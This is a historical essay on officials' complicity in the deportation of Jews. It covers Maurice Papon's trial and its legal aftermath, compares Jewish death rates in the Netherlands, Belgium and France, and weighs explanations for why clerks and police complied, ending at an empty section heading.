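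Near the end of Maurice Papon's trial, his lawyer asked the court to decide whether Papon's resignation would have changed anything for the Jews of Bordeaux, and the court refused. The refusal is understandable in a criminal trial, since a man is not innocent just because someone else would have committed the same crime. But it meant that the verdict did not settle the factual claim behind the lesser-evil argument.

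Papon also denied knowing that the Germans were killing the deportees. The judges who indicted him thought he had been sure the deportees would die, even if he did not know how.

Maurice Papon's most important legal argument was that an accomplice to a crime against humanity had to share the Nazis' ideology. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, rejected this in January 1997, holding that an accomplice need neither support the main perpetrators' policy nor belong to a criminal organisation. Without this ruling, few cases of administrative collaboration could have counted as complicity in crimes against humanity.

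### The split verdict

The trial opened on 8 October 1997, when Papon was 87, and lasted almost six months, with 85 witnesses. On 2 April 1998, after 19 hours of deliberation, the court convicted him of aiding the unlawful arrest and imprisonment of Jews on four convoys, three in 1942 and one in January 1944. It acquitted him of aiding murder and attempted murder, and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

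The jury answered 768 yes-or-no questions without giving reasons for its verdict. It most likely believed that Papon had knowingly helped with illegal arrests but was not certain that he knew the prisoners would be killed. In December 1995 the public prosecutor had proposed trying him over the same four convoys, without a murder charge, but the indicting judges had insisted on a wider case.

Papon called the verdict contradictory. His lawyer had wanted a separate question on whether he knew of a plan to exterminate the Jews, and the court had replied that the questions on crimes against humanity already covered this. If so, Papon argued, the court could not convict him of those crimes and also find that he had not wanted the victims to die. His objection to the questions had merit, but the verdict is consistent if the jurors thought he knew of a plan to persecute Jews without knowing that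 it included killing them. The European Court of Human Rights held that the questions were precise enough to make up for the verdict's lack of reasons.

### Was it too late for a fair trial?

Papon complained that nobody could get a fair trial more than half a century after the events, when many witnesses had died. The European Court of Human Rights replied in *Papon v. France (No. 2)* (2001) that the prosecution had lost witnesses too, and that he had been able to present his version of events.

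Sabatier's death was still a serious loss to Papon, whose defence depended on how the prefecture had divided its powers. The authorities were partly to blame for the delay. An investigating judge had begun questioning witnesses, including Sabatier, in 1983, but had skipped a step required in cases against officials. The Court of Cassation annulled the investigation in 1987, which Papon said had delayed the case by at least four years. However, much of the case rested on documents, which are less affected by time than memories are. The investigators had studied 6,354 of them, although Papon claimed that some in his favour had disappeared.

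He also objected that the 1997 ruling on ideology had changed the law after the event. The European judges answered that the ban on retroactive punishment does not protect acts that were already criminal under principles recognised by civilised nations, and they left the definition of complicity to the French courts. As for the hostile press, they said a former minister had to accept close scrutiny and that no one could expect a calm atmosphere around a trial about Vichy.

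Another objection was that Papon was standing in for a whole regime. His lawyer protested when an American historian of Vichy testified about political history rather than the charges. The trial court had said that it was judging a man and not a state. The more senior Bousquet and his delegate Jean Leguay had escaped trial and were dead by then. That was unfair to their victims, but it did not make Papon less responsible for his own acts. The long delay had also given him a career that an early conviction would have ended.

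Papon fled to Switzerland before the Court of Cassation could hear his appeal in October 1999, and he lost the right to appeal because he had not surrendered to custody. In July 2002 the European Court of Human Rights found that this had denied him access to a court. The finding concerned the appeal, not the verdict, according to the summary of *Papon v. France (no. 2)* (2002). A Paris court released him that September because of his health. His conviction became final in June 2004, and he died in 2007, according to the International Crimes Database's *Papon v. France*.

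### Who had acted, Papon or the prefecture?

The trial court had also ordered Papon to pay the victims' families and associations 4.72 million francs (about €720,000) in damages and costs, and he asked the state to pay it for him. Since 1873, French law has distinguished an official's personal fault from a fault of the service he works for, as Boissard (2002) explained in her legal opinion for the Council of State. Under a 1983 law, the state covers damages caused by the service, while officials pay for their personal faults. If both kinds of fault contributed to the harm, the state and the official share the cost. Papon was in effect asking the judges to attribute the harm to his office rather than to him.

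On 12 April 2002 the Council of State ordered the state to pay half. It found that Papon had shown initiative and zeal beyond what German pressure could explain, and that this was a personal fault even though he had acted in the course of his work. But it also found a separate fault by the French administration. French authorities had created the Mérignac camp, kept a register of Jews and ordered police and officials to help with the arrests and convoys. These acts did not result directly from German coercion, and they would have made the deportations easier whoever held Papon's post.

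The interior minister had denied that the state was liable. An ordinance of August 1944 had declared Vichy's anti-Jewish measures void, and the Council of State had long treated such measures as acts of an illegitimate regime, for which the Republic was not liable. The Council now reasoned that declaring the measures void had amounted to acknowledging that applying them could be a fault.

Political leaders also accepted responsibility on behalf of their states. President Jacques Chirac acknowledged in July 1995 that the French state had helped the occupier. Norway's prime minister apologised in 2012, and the Dutch prime minister did so in 2020.

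The 2002 ruling left open who would pay damages when an official had not gone beyond his instructions, as the judges found Papon personally at fault largely because he had. If a clerk had kept the register accurately and passed on arrest orders exactly as he received them, the state might have had to pay all the damages awarded against him. He could still have been guilty of a crime, because the 1997 ruling did not require that he share the Nazis' aims. Most clerks and constables in the occupied countries were more like this clerk than like Papon.

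## How much of the high Dutch death rate does official compliance explain?

It is hard to say how many people would have lived if a country's officials had done less. Historians have compared countries to try to answer this, and the Netherlands is the most troubling case in western Europe. Griffioen and Zeller estimate in *The Netherlands* that about 104,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews died, or 74 per cent. In Belgium 25,000 of 66,000 died (38 per cent), and in France 80,000 of 320,000 (25 per cent). The Dutch rate was closer to Poland's than to Belgium's, although the Netherlands had a long democratic tradition and comparatively little antisemitism.

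### Why the counts differ

The usual figure for the Netherlands is 102,000 deaths. Griffioen and Zeller's is slightly higher because they also count suicides, deaths in camps and prisons inside the Netherlands, and people who died in hiding or while trying to reach Switzerland or Spain.

The calculated Belgian death rate depends mostly on the estimate of how many Jews lived there in 1940. Older studies put the number at 90,000, which would make the death rate only 28 per cent. *La persécution des Juifs en Belgique et aux Pays-Bas* (Griffioen and Zeller, 1998) uses later research that lowered the estimate to about 65,000.

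The political scientist Ethan Hollander finds a much smaller difference between the two countries in *Swords or Shields* (2011), with rates of 67 per cent for the Netherlands and 53 per cent for Belgium. He counts everyone the Germans deported, including those who came back. He also uses the widest definition of a Jew, because some governments protected assimilated Jews by narrowing the legal one. This adds about 20,000 people with one or two Jewish grandparents to the Dutch total, most of whom the Germans never tried to deport. The narrower Dutch figure of 140,000 is therefore a better basis for judging how thoroughly the Germans and their helpers carried out their plans.

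### The share of arrests by local police

Police cooperation cannot fully explain the high Dutch death rate. France had a lower death rate than the Netherlands or Belgium, even though Griffioen and Zeller estimate that ordinary local police arrested two in three of the Jews deported from France, compared with one in four of those deported from the Netherlands and one in six of those deported from Belgium.

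Arrests are easier to compare as a share of all the Jews in each country. EHRI's comparison, by the same two historians, gives this share for the Netherlands and Belgium, and includes the figures needed to calculate it for France.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in 1940 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Death rate | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Taken by ordinary local police | 26,000 | 4,300 | at least 49,000 |
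| The same, as a share of all Jews | 19% | 7% | 15% |
| Taken in other ways, as a share of all Jews | 58% | 32% | 10% |

The French number includes people who died in French-run internment camps.

Dutch police arrested 19 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands, and Belgian police arrested 7 per cent of those in Belgium. That 12-point difference is about a third of the 36-point gap between the two countries' death rates. The Dutch and French police arrest rates differ by only 4 points, while the death rates differ by 49. The countries differed far more in how many Jews the Germans could seize without the ordinary local police than in how many those police arrested.

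This calculation could be wrong in either direction. It overstates the effect of police compliance if the Germans would have made the arrests anyway, as they did in Brussels. But it also leaves out what officials did before an arrest. Many of the 81,000 people taken in other ways in the Netherlands received a written call-up, or had Germans come to their homes, because a town hall had registered them.

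Official compliance also leaves out Dutch helpers who were not ordinary policemen. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes the Henneicke Column, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who hunted Jews for a bounty and caught about 8,370 people in Amsterdam.

Willy Lages, who headed the German office that organised the deportations from Amsterdam, said after the war that the Germans would not have reached a tenth of their goal without the Dutch police (cited in Bakker 2020, *Afrekening met de ‘Nederlandse paradox’ in de Holocaust*). But Lages was a war criminal with good reason to spread the blame, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the large number of people who were seized by someone other than the Dutch police.

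### German control of the deportations

Griffioen and Zeller's main explanation is that the German police in the Netherlands could organise the deportations almost as they liked. In France they had to bargain with Vichy, and in Belgium with the army. In January 1941 Reeder ruled that the Sipo-SD in Belgium could arrest people only if his military administration ordered the arrest or later approved it. This gave Jews some protection until June 1942.

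The number of German policemen explains less of the high Dutch death rate than one might expect. There were about 34 for every thousand Jews in the Netherlands, 27 in Belgium and 23 in France. The difference in specialised staff was much larger. Between 120 and 140 people in The Hague and Amsterdam worked on the deportations, while the Jewish section in Brussels had 11. The Germans in the Netherlands also had more room for prisoners. In May 1943 the camps at Westerbork and Vught together held some 18,000 Jews, about ten times as many as the Belgian camps at Malines and Breendonk could take.

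Bakker argues instead that the Germans in the Netherlands took no more freedom than their colleagues elsewhere but received more help. His evidence is that in 1942 Berlin raised the Dutch deportation quota from 15,000 to 40,000 and cut the French one from 100,000 to 40,000, changes he attributes to how willing the local authorities were. But by his own figures Berlin also cut the Belgian quota, from 25,000 to 10,000, although he considers the Belgian authorities more willing than the French.

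His example of Karel Frederiks is more convincing. In December 1942 Frederiks forbade the use of the population registers to call up Dutch men for work in Germany, and threatened to resign over it. The deportation of Jews had been going on for almost half a year by then. The Germans might not have accepted the same refusal over the deportations, but Frederiks clearly still believed he could refuse some of their demands.

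### Deception and exemptions

In the summer of 1942, the Germans began by sending written call-ups to Jews in the Netherlands and Belgium, and about half the recipients ignored them. In Belgium, the Germans then sealed off whole districts and arrested everyone they could find, but this worked only briefly. By the end of the year, according to a German report, about 30,000 of the 40,000 Jews still in Belgium had escaped German control.

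The Germans in the Netherlands were more careful. Griffioen and Zeller trace this partly to the Amsterdam strike of February 1941, from which the Germans learned that public violence against Jews could cause serious unrest. Besides using the threat of Mauthausen and the evening arrests, they took hostages in small raids and issued provisional exemptions from deportation. At the end of 1942, about 46,000 Jews had an exemption, and the Germans had already deported some 38,000 others.

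An exemption from deportation gave people a reason to stay at their registered address. The Germans then withdrew the exemptions group by group. Wilhelm Harster, who had commanded the Sipo-SD in the Netherlands, told Munich prosecutors in 1966 that the exemptions had never been meant to last. Between March and July 1943, trains took more than 34,000 people from the Netherlands to the Sobibor extermination camp, and 18 of them survived.

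Croes doubts that the exemptions mattered much outside Amsterdam, where survival was often just as low. In November 1942 Jews in Amsterdam held about 28,800 exemptions and Jews elsewhere held 12,800. But there was still roughly one exemption for every five Jews who had lived outside Amsterdam, compared with rather more than one for every three in the city, so exemptions probably had some effect outside Amsterdam too.

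These methods were German, but they relied on Dutch administrative work. Withdrawing exemptions in stages was useful only if the police knew where the people who held them lived. A fifth of the deportees came from labour camps and Jewish institutions, where the Germans could collect them together. Dutch civil servants had helped to fill the labour camps. The German and Dutch contributions to the death rate therefore cannot be neatly separated.

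### Hiding

Between 25,000 and 30,000 Jews hid in each country. That was about a fifth of the Jews in the Netherlands, but around two fifths of those in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller stress that Belgians faced compulsory labour in Germany from October 1942. Networks for hiding people therefore formed in Belgium about eight months earlier than in the Netherlands, when many Jews could still use them.

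Croes gives more weight to the hunt for people in hiding. He estimates that the Germans and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller think 12,000 is too high, because the camp records behind it include Jews punished for other offences, such as breaking the curfew. Croes thinks the figure may be too low. In Rotterdam, for example, at least 897 Jews were caught in hiding, but Westerbork recorded only 285 punishment cases from the city.

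Even if Croes is right, the hunt for Jews in hiding explains little of the gap in death rates between the Netherlands and Belgium. The 12,000 people caught in the Netherlands were about 9 per cent of the country's Jews, while the 8,240 caught in Belgium were about 12 per cent. The bigger difference is that most Dutch Jews never went into hiding.

Some historians have blamed geography. The American scholar Raul Hilberg argued in 1961 that the Netherlands had no mountains or large forests to hide in, and that in May 1940 its Jews could flee only by sea to England, which very few managed. Griffioen and Zeller answer that 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch people managed to hide from mid-1943 onwards. They also find that only 5,000 to 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 Jews who fled Belgium during the invasion escaped for good. Most returned or were later deported from France.

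### Who the Jews were

About 85 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands belonged to families that had lived there for generations. In Belgium more than 90 per cent were immigrants or refugees, mostly from eastern Europe. Many had already fled persecution and had less faith in official promises. By September 1942 Jewish communists and Zionists in Belgium had set up a joint underground network that worked with the Belgian resistance.

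The historian Bob Moore suggested in 1997 that German Jews in the Netherlands should also have known what to expect and acted sooner. Croes found that they survived more often in Amsterdam, where German Jews held influential posts on the Jewish Council, but not in the country as a whole. Jews of other foreign nationalities had the best chance of survival. Experience of persecution may have helped some people, but it did not reliably protect them.

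In France, foreign Jews were more likely to die than Jewish citizens because Vichy had agreed to hand them over first. About half of the country's Jews were immigrants or refugees, yet they made up more than two thirds of the dead. The low French death rate is an average of about 15 per cent for citizens and 35 per cent for the others.

### Differences between Dutch towns

The Dutch historian Hans Blom, who drew attention in the 1980s to the country's high death rate, put particular weight on its efficient administration, including its nearly complete population register and identity cards that were very hard to forge. He and Moore also thought the Dutch were unusually deferential to authority, and Moore included Dutch Jews in this.

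To test explanations for the high Dutch death rate, Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes compared Jewish survival across municipalities in *‘Gif laten wij niet voortbestaan’* (2004). They checked the lists of Jews that municipalities had drawn up in 1941 and 1942 against a memorial book of the dead, which gave them survival rates for 306 municipalities and more than 126,000 people. The rates varied widely. About 25 per cent of the Jews in Amsterdam survived, 35 per cent in The Hague, 46 per cent in the city of Utrecht and 52 per cent in Enschede, but only 12 per cent in the northern town of Winschoten.

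Croes and Tammes argue that registration cannot explain why survival differed between Dutch towns, because every town registered its Jews in much the same way. That is correct, but Croes goes too far when he concludes that registration cannot explain the low national survival rate either. If registers were thorough in every Dutch town and poorer in Belgian ones, registration could have lowered survival throughout the Netherlands while other causes produced the differences between towns.

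The two researchers also tested the effect of local conditions in 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jews. Fewer Jews survived where more of the policemen were pro-German. They identified pro-German policemen mainly by their dismissal after the war, and the Dutch purge mostly ignored policemen who had simply carried out arrests. The result is therefore better evidence of the effect of ideological collaborators than of ordinary compliance.

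Pro-German mayors made no measurable difference to the death rate. Many Dutch mayors had stayed in office to keep such men out, so this finding is evidence against one form of the lesser-evil argument, at least as far as the Jews were concerned. The evidence is not decisive, because the registers were complete before most of the pro-German mayors took office.

Their test of obedience is less informative, and gives little evidence about clerks who obeyed the town hall. They measured how faithfully Christians in each town voted for the party their church supported, and found that more Jews survived where Christians were more obedient. But Dutch churches had protested against the persecution, so a believer who listened to his minister might well have hidden Jews.

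In the province of Utrecht, the Sipo-SD left most of the search for hidden Jews until 1944 to a branch of the Utrecht city detective force, which it supervised only loosely. The detectives let many people go, sometimes for money, and 51 per cent of the province's Jews survived. In Groningen and Drenthe, which came under the most violent of the Sipo-SD's regional offices, only 20 to 22 per cent survived. Bakker says that in Enschede and Hengelo local authorities refused to cooperate and Jews had better chances. The historian Marjolein Schenkel offers another explanation, that early German roundups in the area in 1941 had prompted Jews and their neighbours to take precautions.

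### Did governments that collaborated save more people?

Hollander's broader argument is that more Jews survived where Germany ruled through an existing government than where it ruled directly. Germany saved troops and money by leaving the government in place and needed its help with the war, so the government could delay or limit deportations without losing its position. By his count, the Germans deported or killed 26 per cent of the Jews in France, 18 per cent in Bulgaria and 6 per cent in Denmark, compared with 67 per cent in the Netherlands and 91 per cent in Poland.

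In *The Banality of Judgment*, Hollander lists mixed reasons for these governments' conduct, including concern for Jewish citizens, national pride, sloppy work and bribes. He does not claim that the governments meant well. He interviewed Papon in 2004 and found his defence intriguing but unconvincing.

Hollander's comparison helps to explain why French police could make so many arrests in a country where most Jews survived. The Germans relied on Vichy's police, so deportations slowed when Vichy held its police back. But some cases in his table are harder to explain this way. Slovakia had its own government, allied with Germany, and lost 80 per cent of its Jews. In Hungary the death rate rose from 8 to 81 per cent after March 1944, which Hollander attributes to direct German rule. Yet Horthy was still head of state that spring, and Hungarian ministries and gendarmes carried out the deportations.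 A government's autonomy protected Jews only when its leaders chose to use it that way.

Hollander also warns against treating his findings as a justification for collaboration. Governments kept their autonomy by serving Germany in other ways, which helped Germany continue killing Jews elsewhere. His findings also do little to justify the conduct of the Dutch secretaries-general, because they had stayed in office without a government behind them and the Germans had taken control of Jewish affairs from them before the deportations began.

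## Why did officials comply: career, law, obedience, fear or prejudice?

Hardly any officials who registered or arrested Jews recorded their reasons at the time. Most gave them after the war, when it was safer to cite orders and danger than ambition or prejudice. Their conduct is better evidence, because each of the usual explanations implies that officials would have complied in some circumstances and stopped in others.

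| Explanation | The best case for it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Career and salary | Officials had families to support, and many had waited years for promotion. | Those with the most to gain are the keenest. |
| Legalism | An official's job is to apply rules, and courts had held that German orders were binding. | Officials refuse when a rule forbids the task or lets them decline it. |
| Obedience to role and superiors | No police force can work if each man chooses his orders. | Conduct changes when the superior's orders change, whoever the victims are. |
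| Fear of punishment | Everyone knew that the Germans sent people to concentration camps. | Compliance falls where refusal is safe. |
| Prejudice | Many officials saw Jews as outsiders whose fate was not their concern. | The same officials protect other victims better. |
| Step-by-step commitment | Each task was only a little worse than the last, and refusing it meant admitting that the last had been wrong. | Officials accept tasks that resemble earlier ones and balk at new kinds. |
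| Belief that German rule would last | Defying a permanent ruler achieves nothing, while a working administration might save part of the country. | Compliance falls as Germany's prospects worsen. |

A constable could fear for his job, respect his chief and care little about foreign Jews at the same time. To separate these motives, we need cases where one condition changed while the others stayed much the same.

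### Arendt's portrait of Eichmann

The most famous account of persecution without hatred concerns a German official, Adolf Eichmann. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, a Jewish refugee from Germany, reported on his trial in Jerusalem in 1961. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she wrote of "the banality of evil", describing Eichmann as a man who spoke in clichés, had hardly any motive beyond his own advancement and never pictured what his work meant for other people.

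Later evidence seriously undermines this portrait. In 1957, while hiding in Argentina, Eichmann gave long recorded interviews to Willem Sassen, a Dutch former SS man. The philosopher Bettina Stangneth used the transcripts and Eichmann's other writings from exile in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011). Among friends, Eichmann had said he would have been satisfied only if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list. In Jerusalem he faced the death penalty, and it suited his defence to present himself as a minor clerk.

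Arendt may have described a real type of official but been wrong to use Eichmann as the example. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch registrar who was very pleased when a German praised his registers, fits her description better. But her mistake is also a reason to be cautious about the evidence on local officials, since most of them, like Eichmann, explained themselves to investigators.

### Milgram's experiments

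In August 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began testing how far ordinary people would obey instructions to hurt someone. His volunteers thought they were helping with a study of memory. The experimenter told each one to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter had four set phrases to use in turn, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

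In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men (65 per cent) continued to 450 volts. He then varied the conditions, usually with 40 new volunteers. With the learner in the same room, 40 per cent continued to the end, and when volunteers had to press his hand onto a metal plate, 30 per cent did. The figure was about 20 per cent when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, and 10 per cent when two people posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, nobody reached the end. But when someone else worked the switch and the volunteer only helped with the word test, 37 of 40 (92.5 per cent) stayed to the end.

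Some of these results closely resemble the historical record. Registry clerks did the supporting work while other people made the arrests. Amsterdam policemen met their victims face to face and most disliked taking away the old, the sick and the weak, according to *Dienaren van het gezag*, a review of Guus Meershoek's book of the same name about the force.

Milgram's percentages can't be applied directly to officials in occupied Europe. His volunteers spent less than an hour in a laboratory, had no career at stake and had been told that the shocks would do no lasting damage. Gina Perry, who studied his archive for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real. The basic result has held up better than the details. In a 2009 study, the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment but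 stopped it at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's.

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher accept these results but deny that they show obedience. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), they point out that the fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order, was the least effective. In Burger's study, nobody who heard it continued. They argue that volunteers continued because they identified with the scientist and believed in the value of his research, and that people do harm when they think it serves a worthy cause.

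This theory can include officials who wanted Germany to lose, because they could believe in another cause, such as keeping Dutch Nazis out of office or, in Lentz's case, good record-keeping. It works well for clerks and secretaries-general but is less convincing for constables who found the arrests repugnant and made them anyway. One could say they identified with their force or their chief, but if any loyalty counts as a cause, the theory becomes very hard to disprove.

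### Browning and Goldhagen on German policemen

Two historians reached opposite conclusions about why the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit, killed Jews. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, its commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told his men that they had to shoot the village's Jews, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the others shot around 1,500 people that day.

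Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), estimated that at least 80 per cent of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 who were ordered to shoot continued until the end. He stressed conformity, since a man who stepped out left the dirty work to his comrades and looked weak, but he also cited deference to authority, ambition and wartime brutalisation. Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same post-war interrogations to argue in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they shared a murderous antisemitism that had long been part of German culture. His main evidence was their gratuitous cruelty and the fact that they could have declined. Browning replied that fourteen Luxembourgers had served in the battalion and, as far as the thin evidence shows, behaved much like the Germans.

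Bakker concludes that Dutch officials were both ordinary officials and Hitler's willing helpers. If "willing" means diligent, he is right. But Goldhagen's explanation depends on a specifically German hatred of Jews, and Bakker himself notes that the Netherlands had no reputation for hostility to them. Browning's account of peer pressure applies more easily to the Netherlands, because in Amsterdam, too, a policeman who objected had most of his colleagues against him.

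The comparison with Antwerp is inexact because Trapp made his offer to the men themselves, while in Antwerp the chiefs had von Falkenhausen's permission to leave such arrests to German police. Their failure to use it is strong evidence about the chiefs but much weaker evidence about their constables.

### Baruch on French officials and Meershoek on Amsterdam

In *Servir l'État français* (1997), Marc Olivier Baruch, a historian and former civil servant, describes French officials who at first welcomed a regime that would let administrators govern without parliament. When their enthusiasm faded, they kept working out of professional habit. They applied the anti-Jewish laws with the same circulars and legal commentaries they used for any other law.

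This explains a great deal in France, where the orders came from the officials' own state, but less elsewhere. Van Goethem, citing Baruch, contrasts French mayors and magistrates, who lost most of their independence and faced constant interference from Vichy, with Belgian mayors and prosecutors, who had real power and dealt with a military administration that was fairly willing to accept a refusal. Antwerp's chiefs had almost no national government above them, so they cannot blame one for their compliance.

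Meershoek looks for the causes of police compliance in Amsterdam before the war. In 1934, after riots in the working-class Jordaan district, the mayor stopped answering to the city council for the conduct of the police. He later had to share control with the procurator-general and the police commissioners. The modernised, more specialised force thus lost touch with the people who might have criticised it. After the February 1941 strike, the Germans dismissed the mayor and the police chief and put Sybren Tulp in charge of a force that already answered mainly to its own hierarchy.

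Tulp belonged to both the NSB and the SS, but he won the trust of a mostly anti-German force. Meershoek (2026) suggests in *‘Een aimabele vent, op het eerste gezicht’* ("A likeable fellow, at first sight") that Tulp, a former colonial soldier who had never taken part in a large operation, may have seen the post as a chance to prove himself.

Majerus considers Meershoek's explanation one of the most convincing for the Dutch case. But the review in *Dienaren van het gezag* reasonably objects that if decades of modernisation had made the police so compliant, their help with the roundups should not have faltered after about a month. The reviewer points to Tulp's death at the end of October 1942 and thinks Meershoek may underestimate the role of individuals. Tulp's death cannot be the whole explanation, because his men had become reluctant some weeks earlier. Modernisation explains why the force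 could work so efficiently under a determined chief, but it does not explain how long its men would tolerate the work.

### Fear and ambition

Of these explanations, fear has the weakest support in the record, at least before 1943. It can account for only one of the Antwerp roundups, that of 28 August 1942, when Erich Holm threatened the police with a prison camp. In Brussels, neither the acting mayor, Jules Coelst, nor his police chief, Louis Van Autgaerden, suffered for refusing. Bovenkerk (2000), in *The other side of the Anne Frank story*, finds that German pressure on Dutch officials was negligible in the first phase of the occupation, when clerks compiled the registers.

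Jozef De Potter, Antwerp's chief of police, raised the subject of coercion on 21 November 1942, after the prosecutor Édouard Baers had called such arrests illegal. He telephoned Baers to ask whether he should regard himself as under a moral threat that he could not escape. Baers replied that this was a matter for the case law. A frightened man would not normally need to ask a prosecutor whether he was under threat, so De Potter seems to have been looking for a defence.

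Salaries explain why most officials did not resign, but not why some complied and others didn't, because the Brussels policemen had salaries too. Ambition better explains why some were unusually eager. The clearest examples in *Dienaren van het gezag* are detectives. J. Grevelink and J.W. Kallenborn were able inspectors whom staff cuts and rigid promotion rules had held back in the 1930s. During the occupation they took charge of a new national detective centre, with the rank of commissioner, and felt a strong professional bond with their German colleagues.

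Inspector H.J. Moll of Amsterdam had no sympathy for Nazism. In 1940 a superior had reported, as a point in his favour, that he took very little interest in politics. In October 1942 a resistance group led by Theo Dobbe, who was hiding Jews, stole ration cards from an office in Joure, in the northern Netherlands. Moll joined the investigation under a German detective he got on with. One of his men later recalled him saying in the car, "This is the chance of your life." The search led the police to Dobbe's hiding places and at least seven Jews, five of whom died in extermination camps. Moll was apparently excited by an important case and could pursue it without hating Jews.

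Not all his detectives shared his excitement, though they might have gained from the same success. The prospect of advancement therefore mattered only to some men.

### Law, orders and routine

Legal rules influenced some officials to comply and others to refuse. Majerus argues that Belgian mayors asked whether they had the right to arrest Jews, not whether it was acceptable. In Brussels this reasoning led to a refusal, but the chiefs in Antwerp, who had the same letter from von Falkenhausen, used it to justify taking part. If legalism had been the main cause, they should have welcomed a rule that excused them from taking part. Legal reasoning seems to have guided clerks, who received finished instructions from a ministry, more than it guided chiefs who could choose between interpretations.

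The conduct of the Brussels police supports obedience to superiors as an explanation, because it changed when their superiors changed. In late September 1942 the Germans merged the municipalities into Greater Brussels and made Jan Grauls, who was close to the Flemish nationalist VNV, its mayor. In April 1943 a member of a Nazi motor corps brought a Jewish woman who was not wearing a star to a police station. The officer on duty checked with headquarters and then took her to the Sipo-SD. In October 1943 the Germans wanted lists of Jews from five countries, and a district head in Anderlecht hesitated until Grauls's office approved. Majerus notes that in both cases the subordinates had doubts and their superiors told them to go ahead. He regards the evidence as scattered, but it is consistent with the conduct of the Hungarian gendarmes, who followed orders both to deport Jews and to leave Budapest.

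Antwerp constables gave similar reasons when investigators questioned them after the liberation. Van Goethem quotes one who said they naturally had to follow De Potter's order because he was their direct superior. Another said that as a subordinate he could not answer for "this sad task". These statements were self-serving, but they are plausible in a force whose chief taught the course on professional duties at its police school and described two years of making arrests for the Germans as "duty done".

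Obedience can explain why constables followed a chief, but someone at the top first had to decide whose orders to follow. De Potter's own conduct is harder to explain by obedience. No Belgian superior had ordered the roundup of 15 August, and he had partly defined his duty to the Germans himself.

Routine made that decision easier. By 1941 the Antwerp municipal telephone directory listed an extension for "Register of Jews – refugees", and towns used preprinted forms to tell each other when a Jew moved house. The police had done smaller tasks of the same kind before they took part in the roundups. Bakker calls the Dutch version "cumulative collaboration", which began with the top officials and spread down through the whole administration.

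However, the earlier steps did not make the later ones inevitable. Officials in Brussels registered Jews as thoroughly as those in Antwerp, but then refused to hand out stars or make arrests. Majerus suggests that the Brussels mayors had more time to think because they decided collectively. An earlier mass arrest of Belgian officers had also shocked them. As this explanation predicts, an unfamiliar demand could make officials reconsider. In Antwerp, the chiefs saw the August roundup as similar to what they had already done.

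### The expected German victory

An official's view of who would win the war could affect how he behaved. In a letter from November 1940, the son of Maurice Boute, a Brussels policeman, told a friend that his father supported the New Order but still thought Britain might win, and feared reprisals if it did. Boute became head of the Greater Brussels police two years later, and Majerus says that he never displayed his convictions openly during the occupation. By the same reasoning, an official who opposed the Germans could cooperate because he expected them to win.

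Van Goethem argues that administrations in a crisis try above all to preserve their institutions, and that in 1940 this meant preparing for a Europe under German control. This explains the concessions that autumn well. It also fits De Potter, who distinguished himself in the resistance, but only in January 1944.

Elsewhere, the timing of compliance matches belief in a German victory less closely. The Brussels authorities began to resist in July 1941, when German armies were advancing rapidly into the Soviet Union. Lentz's office was still trying to obtain details missing from registration forms in March 1944. Belief in a German victory helped to start compliance, but clerks with an established routine did not need it to continue.

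### When the victims changed

Compulsory labour in Germany provides the best test of whether prejudice explains compliance, because officials who had helped to persecute Jews now had to act against their non-Jewish neighbours. Baers, who intervened for Belgian workers but not for Jews, is the obvious example. But the war was turning against Germany in the same weeks, so his case cannot show whether he intervened because of who the victims were or because of how the war was going.

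Two other officials make a clearer comparison because they treated the two groups differently at the same time. Narcisse Rulot shielded Belgian railwaymen from the labour draft but did not protect Jews from deportation on his trains, and Karel Frederiks made a similar distinction over the Dutch population registers. The main difference between each man's two decisions was whose lives were at stake, since his career prospects, legal training and view of the war cannot have differed much between them.

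The comparison shows that these officials could recognise an unacceptable order and knew how to refuse it. Any explanation based on their being unable to refuse is therefore wrong, whether it relies on fear, law or obedience. But the comparison does not prove hatred of Jews, because Rulot was directly responsible for his employees, and the Germans may have seemed more open to argument about labour than about deportation.

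### Paperwork and arrests

Routine and legalism best explain why officials did the paperwork, together with the belief in 1940 that Germany had won. Clerks worked at a distance from the harm, their instructions looked like any others, and almost nobody threatened them. Pride in good work explains some of the extra care they took over the registers. The volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiments who assisted while someone else operated the shock switch are a fair comparison, although they had only minutes to reconsider and a registry clerk had months.

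Policemen saw the children they were taking away, so distance cannot explain the arrests. Direct orders from a chief, pressure from colleagues and the habit of fetching people for the Germans explain them better. Fear became a serious reason in 1943. Hatred and greed are plain among those who specialised in hunting Jews. Anne Frank House records that thefts by Amsterdam's Jewish Affairs Office got so out of hand that the German security service took it over in early 1943.

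Some motives cannot be separated. A policeman's chief gave him his orders and also controlled his promotion, so obeying usually helped his career. In Antwerp, the police formed the habit of arresting people for the Germans by obeying earlier orders. The city's mayor, Leon Delwaide, expected Germany to win and also sympathised with the New Order, and no document shows which mattered more to him.

### Prejudice without Nazi convictions

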